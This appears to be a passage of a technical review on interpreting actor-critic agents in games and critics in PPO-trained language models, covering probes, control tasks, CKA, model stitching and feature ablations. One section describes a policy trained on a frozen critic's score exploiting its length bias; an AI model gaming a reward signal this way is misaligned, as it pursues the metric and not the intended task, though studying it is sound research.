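Researchers usually find a candidate feature through attribution, but they should confirm its role by changing the game. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* reviewed 46 claims based on saliency maps and found that only three had further experimental evidence. The study also tested three hypotheses of this kind on Atari agents, using a version of the games in which the researchers could move objects directly.

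In Breakout, the maps highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright region should have moved with the bricks when they were shifted sideways. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Resetting, randomizing, freezing or counting down the score harmed play to different degrees, but the maps stayed nearly the same. Measurements also showed almost no relation between an enemy's distance from the player and its brightness, although nearby enemies had seemed brighter.

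The choice of frames can also hide a feature. Langosco's team ran the published CoinRun network on levels with a moved coin, and used those levels both to choose the most important directions and to compute the attributions. Hilton pointed out that a weaker attribution might have kept the coin direction off the list, even if that direction still affected the value. Choosing the directions on ordinary levels first would avoid this problem.

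He also noted that a coin's attribution can fall either because the coin detector responds less or because the value depends less on the detector. Recording the detector's activation would help distinguish the two. The levels also differed more from the network's training levels than the team may have realized. They came from the Procgen version of CoinRun, which lacks the grey squares that showed the agent its velocity in the version it had trained on.

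Feature labels also need checking, because researchers often name a feature after the images that activate it most, and these are extreme cases. One CoinRun feature had buzzsaws in all its top examples, but it often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw on them.

If adding and removing the object changes the value as the attribution predicts, the critic's output depends on that object. If the researcher finds no effect, they may have looked in the wrong layer.

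### Looking for the feature in the actor

In a shared trunk, the critic's direction is also a direction in the actor's features, so the researcher can directly test whether the policy responds to it. The overlap between the two heads in the last shared layer gives a quick first indication of whether it does.

If the actor and critic are separate networks, unit 12 in one doesn't correspond to unit 12 in the other, even if they have the same architecture. A probe trained on the critic therefore can't be reused on the actor, so the most direct approach is to train a new probe for the same property on the actor's features.

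However, a probe can succeed by learning the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a check for this, using probes that identified parts of speech from a language model's features. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on this control task, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The gap between the two scores, which they call selectivity, was 26 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the other, so the more powerful probe's high score was much weaker evidence about the features.

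In a game, a probe might have memorized that a buzzsaw appears after 40 steps in a particular level. Testing it on levels that neither the agent nor the probe was trained on removes that shortcut. To check whether the probe relies on elapsed time, a researcher could use a control from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position in a sequence, so a probe trained on them can learn only how common each label is at that position. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026), a study of robot policies, similarly checks whether its probes still work when they compare states from the same task and time step.

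A probe on the raw observation is another useful comparison. *Claim Laundering* (2026) examines models that estimate whether an agent's action succeeded. On descriptions of phone screens, probes of the models' hidden states scored 0.77 to 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a classifier given only the text scored 0.59. The models had evidently made the answer easier to extract.

Control tasks assume that the features can't help with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption because one of its probes reached 74 percent on a control task, even though other tests suggested that the probe learned little by itself. So a poor selectivity score doesn't prove that the property is missing. A failed probe doesn't prove it either, because the actor might encode the property in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

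### Comparing whole layers

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures the similarity of two layers without matching their units. The researcher runs the same $n$ frames through both networks and puts the actor's features in a table $X$ and the critic's in a table $Y$, with one row per frame, and subtracts each column's mean. The linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F},$$

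where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result is 1 if the layers differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if no feature in one correlates with any feature in the other.

A CKA score, whether high or low, doesn't show whether the actor encodes a particular feature. Suppose both networks encode the same nine independent features with equal variance, and the critic also encodes a tenth, for buzzsaws. CKA is then $9/(3\sqrt{10})$, or about 0.95, although the actor doesn't encode buzzsaws. If the tenth feature had three times the standard deviation of the others, CKA would fall to 0.32, although the actor would still share the other nine features with the critic.

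Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's features. To look for the critic's features in the actor, a researcher connects the actor's lower layers to the critic's frozen upper layers through a small trainable linear layer. If the combined network reproduces the critic's values on new frames, including the drop when a buzzsaw appears, the actor's features contain enough information for that response. The linear layer may produce part of this response itself, so the test needs a control with untrained lower layers. Stitching the critic's lower layers to the actor's upper layers instead tests whether the critic's features contain the information the actor needs.

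Both methods, like a probe, can only show that the information is present.

### Changing the feature inside the actor

The simplest edit deletes one direction from a layer, as in the buzzsaw experiment, but it's easy to delete the wrong one. Suppose a layer has two units with activations $f$ and $f+g$, where $f$ is the feature of interest and $g$ is an unrelated feature with the same variance. A perfect probe for $f$ uses only the first unit. Deleting the probe's direction sets that unit to zero, but the second unit still has a correlation of 0.71 with $f$.

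When $f$ rises by 1, both units rise by 1, so the feature moves the activations along the direction $(1,1)$. Deleting that direction removes $f$ and leaves only the difference between the units, which is $g$. For a yes-or-no feature, the researcher can estimate this direction by subtracting the average activation without the feature from the average with it.

In Luo and colleagues' experiments with language-model agents, the choice of edit affected the results. Edits along the direction of a value probe had small and inconsistent effects on which action the model preferred. Edits based on how hidden states naturally change with an action's value shifted that preference more consistently, especially in later layers. Neither random edits of the same size nor edits fitted to shuffled data did so consistently.

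After the edit, the researcher should train a new probe. If it still finds the feature, the edit was incomplete, perhaps because of a second detector like the one that let the edited CoinRun agent keep avoiding many buzzsaws. If the probe can't find the feature and the agent's behavior hasn't changed, that is reasonable evidence that the policy doesn't use the feature at that layer. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) applies the same logic to language models by erasing a property and measuring how their predictions change.

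A researcher can measure the effect by running the original and edited actors on the same frames and comparing their action probabilities. *Breaking Habits* (2025) makes a similar comparison after a change in the game, measuring the Kullback-Leibler divergence between an agent's action probabilities with and without a key it needs. Agents trained on action values sometimes learned policies that didn't rely on the key, and training on advantages made this less likely.

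Action probabilities can hide an edit's effect when the agent is nearly certain. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studied VPT, a Minecraft agent that often assigns a probability above 99.99 percent to attacking a tree in front of it. Removing the output of a single attention head, one of the parts that gather information from recent frames, influenced VPT's actions only when the agent was uncertain. Suppose an edit lowers the score of one of two actions by 2. If that action had a probability of 99.99 percent, it falls only to 99.93 percent, but if it had a probability of 60 percent, it falls to 17 percent. The researcher should therefore also compare differences between action scores and include frames where the agent is uncertain.

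Behavior over whole episodes also matters, because small shifts can add up and large ones can be harmless. Measuring it takes many episodes, since some behaviors are rare. When Jucys and colleagues gave VPT enough logs to make a crafting table, it dropped them on the first try and went to chop trees. It didn't do this again until more than 500 episodes later.

Any edit can harm an agent by producing activations it has never encountered. To guard against this, a researcher can replace the feature's activation with the one from another real frame, or delete random directions for comparison. The random directions should account for about as much variation as the feature does, since most directions in a 512-unit layer account for very little. To find out whether the critic reading helped, the researcher should also remove features that are just as easy to decode but barely affect the critic's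 value estimate.

### A maze agent and a Sokoban agent

Two studies made successful edits of this kind without using a critic. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere after training, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went toward the top-right corner.

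The network has a layer about halfway through with 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid. Mini and colleagues picked out by eye 11 channels that seemed to track the cheese. To test them, they replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze and checked the agent's most likely action at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. Across 200 mazes, the action changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the policy largely through the cheese's position, but they also carry other information that affects it.

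Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often drew the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. Mini and colleagues measured this with the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are per-step averages, not success rates. The chance of following a ten-step path without deviating is 1.3 percent at 0.647 per step and 2.6 percent at 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

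They also subtracted the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese, which made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding it had no effect, so a researcher who had tried only the addition might have wrongly concluded that the policy didn't use the difference.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent's recurrent layers keep 32 numbers for each square of the board. They trained linear probes on these numbers to predict whether the agent would next step onto the square and from which direction. A second set of probes predicted whether the agent would next push a box off the square and in which direction. Both sets did far better than probes trained on the raw board.

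They then designed levels in which either the agent or a box had a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. To change its plan, they added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with directions from randomly initialized probes, scaled to about the same length as the trained probes' directions.

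| Edited layer | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure covers 200 levels and five probes. The random edits redirected the agent in about 30 percent of cases, which shows why a control is necessary. Their success rates had standard deviations of up to 38 points, so a single random direction would have been a poor comparison. The trained probes' directions still clearly did better. Unlike the value probes of Luo and colleagues, they both predicted the agent's choices and controlled them, perhaps because they represented planned moves instead of how good a move was.

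Neither study shows whether a critic would have led researchers to the same features. In the maze, researchers could easily record the value output while editing the cheese channels, provided the value head shares the policy's trunk. No study from 2026 appears to have edited a trained actor and its critic side by side. Luo and colleagues come closest, but their agents have no critic, and they fitted the value probe after training.

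### Separating features that usually occur together

An edit can remove two features at once if the network encodes them along similar directions. Changing the game can help separate their effects. For example, if coins and walls always appear together, the researcher can build levels with both, only a coin, only a wall, and neither, then compare the agent's actions at the same spot.

Mini and colleagues statistically analyzed about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict its choice even after they accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. This suggests that the agent responded partly to how close the cheese looked, although straight-line distance is a poor guide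 to the length of the route through a maze.

Jucys and colleagues tested whether VPT responds to tree trunks or only to their appearance by placing a villager in brown clothes under green leaves. VPT punched the villager to death in about 30 percent of episodes. It had apparently learned to attack anything brown below something green, which was nearly always a tree during training.

If the agent's behavior follows one feature when the other is absent, that feature can drive the policy without the other. If it follows neither, the unfamiliar scene may have disrupted the feature detectors, so the researcher should check that they still respond. Unfamiliarity can also distort the critic, which is one reason the permeable-wall result is hard to interpret. Unusual levels are most informative when the same feature also passes the test inside the network.

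### An invented example with two agents

The agents and numbers in this example are invented. In a running game, the agent jumps over pits, and the sky darkens as time runs out. A researcher trains one agent with a shared trunk and another with separate networks. In both, the critic has a "dark sky" feature that lowers its value estimate, which makes sense because less time remains to earn rewards.

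For the shared-trunk agent, the researcher tests the critic's direction in the last shared layer. For the agent with separate networks, they train a new probe on the actor's last hidden layer. Half of the frames have a dark sky, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. The researcher deletes the feature from each layer, compares jump probabilities on the same frames, and has each agent play 5,000 levels before and after the deletion. As a control, they delete 20 random directions that account for similar amounts of variation.

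| Measurement | Shared trunk | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 98% | 81% |
| Accuracy on shuffled labels | 51% | 52% |
| Accuracy of a new probe after deletion | 52% | 51% |
| Average shift in jump probability | 0.5 points | 9.0 points |
| Same shift for random directions | 0.2–0.9 points | 0.3–1.1 points |
| Levels with a fall, before and after | 3.0%, 3.1% | 3.0%, 11.4% |
| Verdict | present, no sign of use | drives the policy |

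The shared trunk encodes darkness almost perfectly, but deleting that information changes the policy no more than deleting a random direction does. The separate actor encodes darkness less clearly but depends on it much more. Relying on probe accuracy, or on whether the networks shared a trunk, would have led to the wrong conclusion about both agents.

The researcher still doesn't know why the separate actor responds to darkness. In the training levels, pits also get wider toward the end, so a dark sky could signal the agent to jump earlier. To test this, the researcher builds levels with narrow pits under a dark sky and wide pits under a bright one. The agent jumps early at the narrow pits and too late at the wide ones. The actor is using the sky to judge pit width, whereas the critic uses it to estimate how much time is left.

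## What do critic readings show in language models?

Engineers also use PPO to train language models. The language model is the actor, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of one). Many current methods compare several answers to the same prompt instead of training a critic, but critics are still common enough in work on reasoning models to be worth reading.

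### Predicting the end of an unfinished answer

The reward usually comes only at the end, when a reward model (a network trained to imitate human judgments) or an answer-checking program scores the complete text, and it is normally not discounted. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the value of a partly written answer is the probability that the policy will finish it correctly. Suppose a model has set up an equation and has a 60 percent chance of reaching the right result. It then drops a minus sign, and its chance falls to 20 percent. An accurate critic's output falls from 0.6 to 0.2, so the temporal-difference error for that step is −0.4.

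Researchers can check such a critic more easily than one in most games. They can restore any state exactly by giving the model the same unfinished answer, then sample many endings and compare the fraction that are correct with the critic's estimate. *TPPO* (2026) does this and shows reasoning steps where a PPO critic's estimate moved in the wrong direction. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often such errors occur, but they are a good reason to run the check before treating a rise in the critic's estimate as progress.

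Engineers connect the critic to the policy in three main ways:

| Arrangement | Origin of the features the critic reads | Does the value loss change the policy network? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate value model | a reward model or a copy of the policy, then value training | no |
| Value head on the policy's trunk, trained jointly | the policy network, shaped by both losses | yes |
| Value predictor on the policy's hidden states, with gradients stopped | the policy network, shaped by pretraining and the policy loss | no |

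### Critics that start as reward models

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They fitted a reward model to people's choices between pairs of summaries, then used PPO to maximize

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for summary $y$ of post $x$, and the second term penalizes the policy $\pi$ for drifting from the supervised model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ it started as. The critic predicts both terms together. A drop in its output can mean that the summary is getting worse, or just that the policy is about to write something the original model wouldn't have.

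Stiennon and colleagues used a separate transformer as the critic, the same size as the policy and starting as a copy of the reward model. An earlier project had used one shared network, but they separated the two because value updates could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. This risk hardly exists in Procgen, where the trunk starts with random weights and the value loss helps it learn to recognize objects. A pretrained language model already has useful features that value updates can damage, and it has less to gain from the value loss.

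In their ablation, separate networks clearly earned more reward than a shared one. Separation also let the critic start from the reward model, which may account for some of the gain. The ablation compared only rewards, so it doesn't show how the features of the two designs differed. OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, also used a separate critic initialized from the reward model. The critic had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, so their units can't match one to one.

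A critic that starts as a reward model can keep that model's biases. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, using a 32-billion-parameter model that writes long chains of reasoning about competition mathematics. A reward model learns to score only complete answers, and it tends to score an unfinished answer lower the earlier it breaks off. As a critic, it therefore predicts more reward as the answer gets longer, regardless of the new text's content.

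Suppose the critic's output rises by 0.001 with every token of a 1,000-token answer. Each temporal-difference error is then 0.001 too high. With $\lambda = 0.95$, this raises the advantage estimate by about $0.001/0.05 = 0.02$ for tokens far from the end, and by less for tokens near it. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern in their advantage estimates. They attribute to it the sharp drop in answer length and the fall in scores that followed.

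Studying that critic would show that it responds strongly to how complete an answer looks. This feature came from the reward model, and the policy may not encode it at all, but it still changed the policy's behavior through the advantage estimates.

Yuan and colleagues fixed the problem by pretraining the critic. They froze the policy, had it write answers, and trained the critic on the final rewards before PPO began. The value loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. They interpret the fast stage as the critic adjusting to the range of the rewards, and the slow stage as the critic learning which tokens help. During the fast stage, the critic's readings probably still reveal more about the reward model than about the policy's chances of success. After 100 steps of PPO, accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was 20.6 percent with 50 steps of critic pretraining,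 30.1 percent with 100, and 25.1 percent with 150.

They also gave the critic its own $\lambda$ of 1. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 percent, in the training target for a token 100 places before the end. The rest of the target comes from the critic's predictions for later tokens, so errors from its starting weights can take a long time to disappear from its predictions early in an answer. Researchers should be especially cautious about reading a critic trained with $\lambda = 0.95$ at those early tokens.

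With both changes, PPO's AIME score rose from 5.6 to 41.9 percent. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) added five more changes and reached 60 percent on the 2024 exam, compared with 11 percent without value pretraining and 5 percent for ordinary PPO. Both studies judged critics by exam scores, answer lengths and training stability, and did not test whether the critic and the policy share features.

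### When the critic becomes the reward

In ordinary PPO, real rewards limit how far the policy can follow the critic's mistakes. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) removes that limit. It takes a policy and a critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics, freezes the critic, and trains the policy further with the critic's calibrated output as the only reward.

The critic's score depended partly on answer length, which the policy could exploit. When the score was used as a continuous reward, performance first rose above that of fully supervised PPO and then fell. Correcting the score for length and converting it to pass or fail stopped the policy from exploiting length.

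This is a rare case where a critic's quirk is a good predictor of what the policy will learn, because training rewards the policy for following it. This doesn't show that the original policy, trained on real rewards, had the same preference about length.

### Critics that start as copies of the policy

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), the policy and the critic start from the same Qwen-2.5 base model, with either 7 or 32 billion parameters. The critic also gets a value head with random initial weights. The two networks share no weights during training, and the critic takes 12 optimization steps for each policy step. *Open Vision Reasoner* (2025), which trains a model to reason about images, uses the same arrangement with four critic steps per policy step and a critic learning rate five times the policy's.

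When the critic and policy start as copies of the same base model, unit 12 of the critic and unit 12 of the policy begin as the same unit. A researcher who finds a direction in the critic can therefore try it in the policy before training a new probe. How well this works depends on how much the two networks have diverged. The critic takes more steps, so it has probably moved further from the base model. Comparing both networks with the base model would show which features value training added, but these projects report how well the models learned to reason, not how their features diverged.

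Readings from some newer critics are harder to relate to the policy. AsyPPO, one of the recent critic methods described in *S3AC* (2026), uses an ensemble of critics, so its estimates don't come from a single set of features. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) proposes a critic that writes out its reasoning before it gives a value. That text is easier to follow than an attribution map, but the critic wrote it, so it may not explain why the policy produced its output.

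### Value heads on the policy's own trunk

A value head on a language model is usually a single linear layer (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026), as in the game-playing agents. It takes as input the hidden state at the latest token, which is the list of numbers the model also uses to compute its scores for the next token.

In a game with 15 actions, the policy head could respond to at most 14 directions of the last shared layer. Language models don't have this limit in practice. Qwen3-4B, for example, has 2,560 numbers in each hidden state and a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so its policy head can respond to essentially every direction, including the value head's. But a few tokens usually hold almost all the probability, and changing the scores of the others has no visible effect. Overlap between the two heads is therefore even weaker evidence than it was in the games that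 the policy uses the value head's direction.

If both losses train the trunk, value training may have added the feature that researchers find through the value head, as in value distillation. A researcher could test this by training the same probe on the jointly trained model, the model from before PPO, and a model from a second PPO run that blocks the value gradient. If the feature is equally easy to decode in all three, the value loss probably didn't add it. Among these language-model studies, only Stiennon and colleagues trained a shared network with both losses, and they didn't examine its features.

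Recent designs often keep the shared trunk but stop the value gradient from reaching it. *ADAPT* (2026) does this in a model that navigates unlit industrial sites by sound and depth, because the policy and value losses can interfere while the critic is still adjusting to the scale of the returns. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) does it for language-model agents that act over several turns. Its value head is a small two-layer network that reads the hidden state just before each action. To get training targets, the method runs four continuations from selected points in an episode and records their outcomes.

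This head depends on the policy's own features, but it also reflects earlier versions of the policy. It is trained on data from the latest ten training steps. A second copy of the head computes the credit for each action from the current model's hidden states, using weights that are a running average over roughly 200 steps. As with PPG's auxiliary head, a researcher should refit the head on fresh data before interpreting an odd value.

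### A linear probe in place of a critic

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, replaced the critic with a linear probe. For Qwen3-4B, the probe receives the hidden states from layer 19, averaged separately over the last ten tokens of the prompt and the last ten tokens of the reasoning. Its other inputs are three measures of entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. From these 5,123 numbers, the probe predicts how often the policy answers that prompt correctly.

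The policy writes two answers to each prompt, and the probe's prediction from one serves as the baseline for the other. If the baseline came from the same answer, a probe that could tell perfectly whether an answer was right would predict 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. In practice, using the same answer lowered the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 50.1 to 40.7 percent. PPO with a separate full-sized critic scored 49.3 percent.

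Choi and colleagues also compared the probe's predictions with those of separately trained critics, using four models and five datasets. The probe's predictions correlated better with actual success rates in 18 of the 20 cases. On one mathematics dataset with Qwen3-4B, the correlation was 0.87 for the probe and 0.68 for the critic.

However, the probe had an advantage in this comparison, because the critic received only the prompt, while the probe also had information from a complete answer. In a similar test on the same model and source of problems, a probe limited to the prompt's hidden states reached only 0.57. Given equal information, the separate critic may well predict better.

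No gradient from the probe reaches the policy, so the policy must have acquired the information through pretraining or the policy loss. This is good evidence that the policy's hidden states contain information about value in models of up to 120 billion parameters. But the study measured only prediction accuracy and training results, not whether the policy uses this information.

Entropy alone, without any hidden states, gave a correlation of 0.78. Entropy summarizes the policy's own token probabilities, and a model is more often wrong when those probabilities are spread over many tokens. Value and behavior would therefore be correlated even if nothing in the network estimated the chance of success and acted on the estimate. The choice of layer hardly mattered, with a correlation of 0.81 for layer 1 and 0.83 for layer 19, perhaps because both versions apparently included the entropy measures.

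### Removing the neurons behind a value probe

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, did intervene. They trained a two-layer probe to predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer would be correct, then ranked the neurons (single entries of the hidden state) by how heavily the probe weighted them. Fewer than 1 percent of the neurons, which they called value neurons, were enough for the probe to predict about as well as before.

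They then set the top 1 percent of neurons to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model and tested the model on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. They repeated this for layers 2 to 5 and for equally large sets of neurons chosen in other ways.

| Neurons set to zero | Average accuracy | Range over the four layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | – |
| Value neurons | 20.3% | 1.2–37.0% |
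| Random neurons | 74.6% | 73.4–77.0% |
| Neurons behind a probe for the next token | 76.4% | 75.2–77.4% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6% | 61.6–75.4% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 65.8% | 48.2–74.8% |

The model clearly depends on the neurons that the value probe weighted most, but it's less clear that it depends on them for information about value, because one neuron can contribute to many features and setting it to zero damages all of them. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, partly because the selected neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations. They did test several known kinds of extreme neurons and weights in layer 2, and removing those did much less harm.

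Xu and colleagues also found that removing value neurons from layer 2 hurt reasoning but had little effect on factual recall. Accuracy fell by 40 points on grade-school mathematics, but rose by 4 points on one set of factual questions and fell by 3 on another. They take this as a sign that the neurons are specifically related to reward.

Answer length could also explain the difference. If the damage gave every token a 0.1 percent chance of ruining the answer, a 5-token factual answer would remain correct 99.5 percent of the time, but a 500-token derivation only 61 percent. Testing the edited model on long texts that need little reasoning, such as copying or translation, would help distinguish the two explanations.

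The probe itself may rely on something simpler than an estimate of success. Given only the question, it averaged 0.67 at telling future successes from failures, where 0.5 is chance. Question length alone scored 0.62, and for one of the four models it beat the probe on both benchmarks. Some value neurons may therefore track how long or complicated a problem is, which is information a model needs for many reasons.

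Luo and colleagues' edits along a value probe's direction had much weaker effects. The two studies used different models and tasks, but we'd expect this difference if value neurons carry much besides value. A more precise experiment would change only the part of the hidden state that encodes predicted value, midway through a solution, and count how often the model gives up its current approach. If lowering the value made the model start over more often, and random changes of the same size didn't, that would be much better evidence that the policy acts on its own estimate of success.
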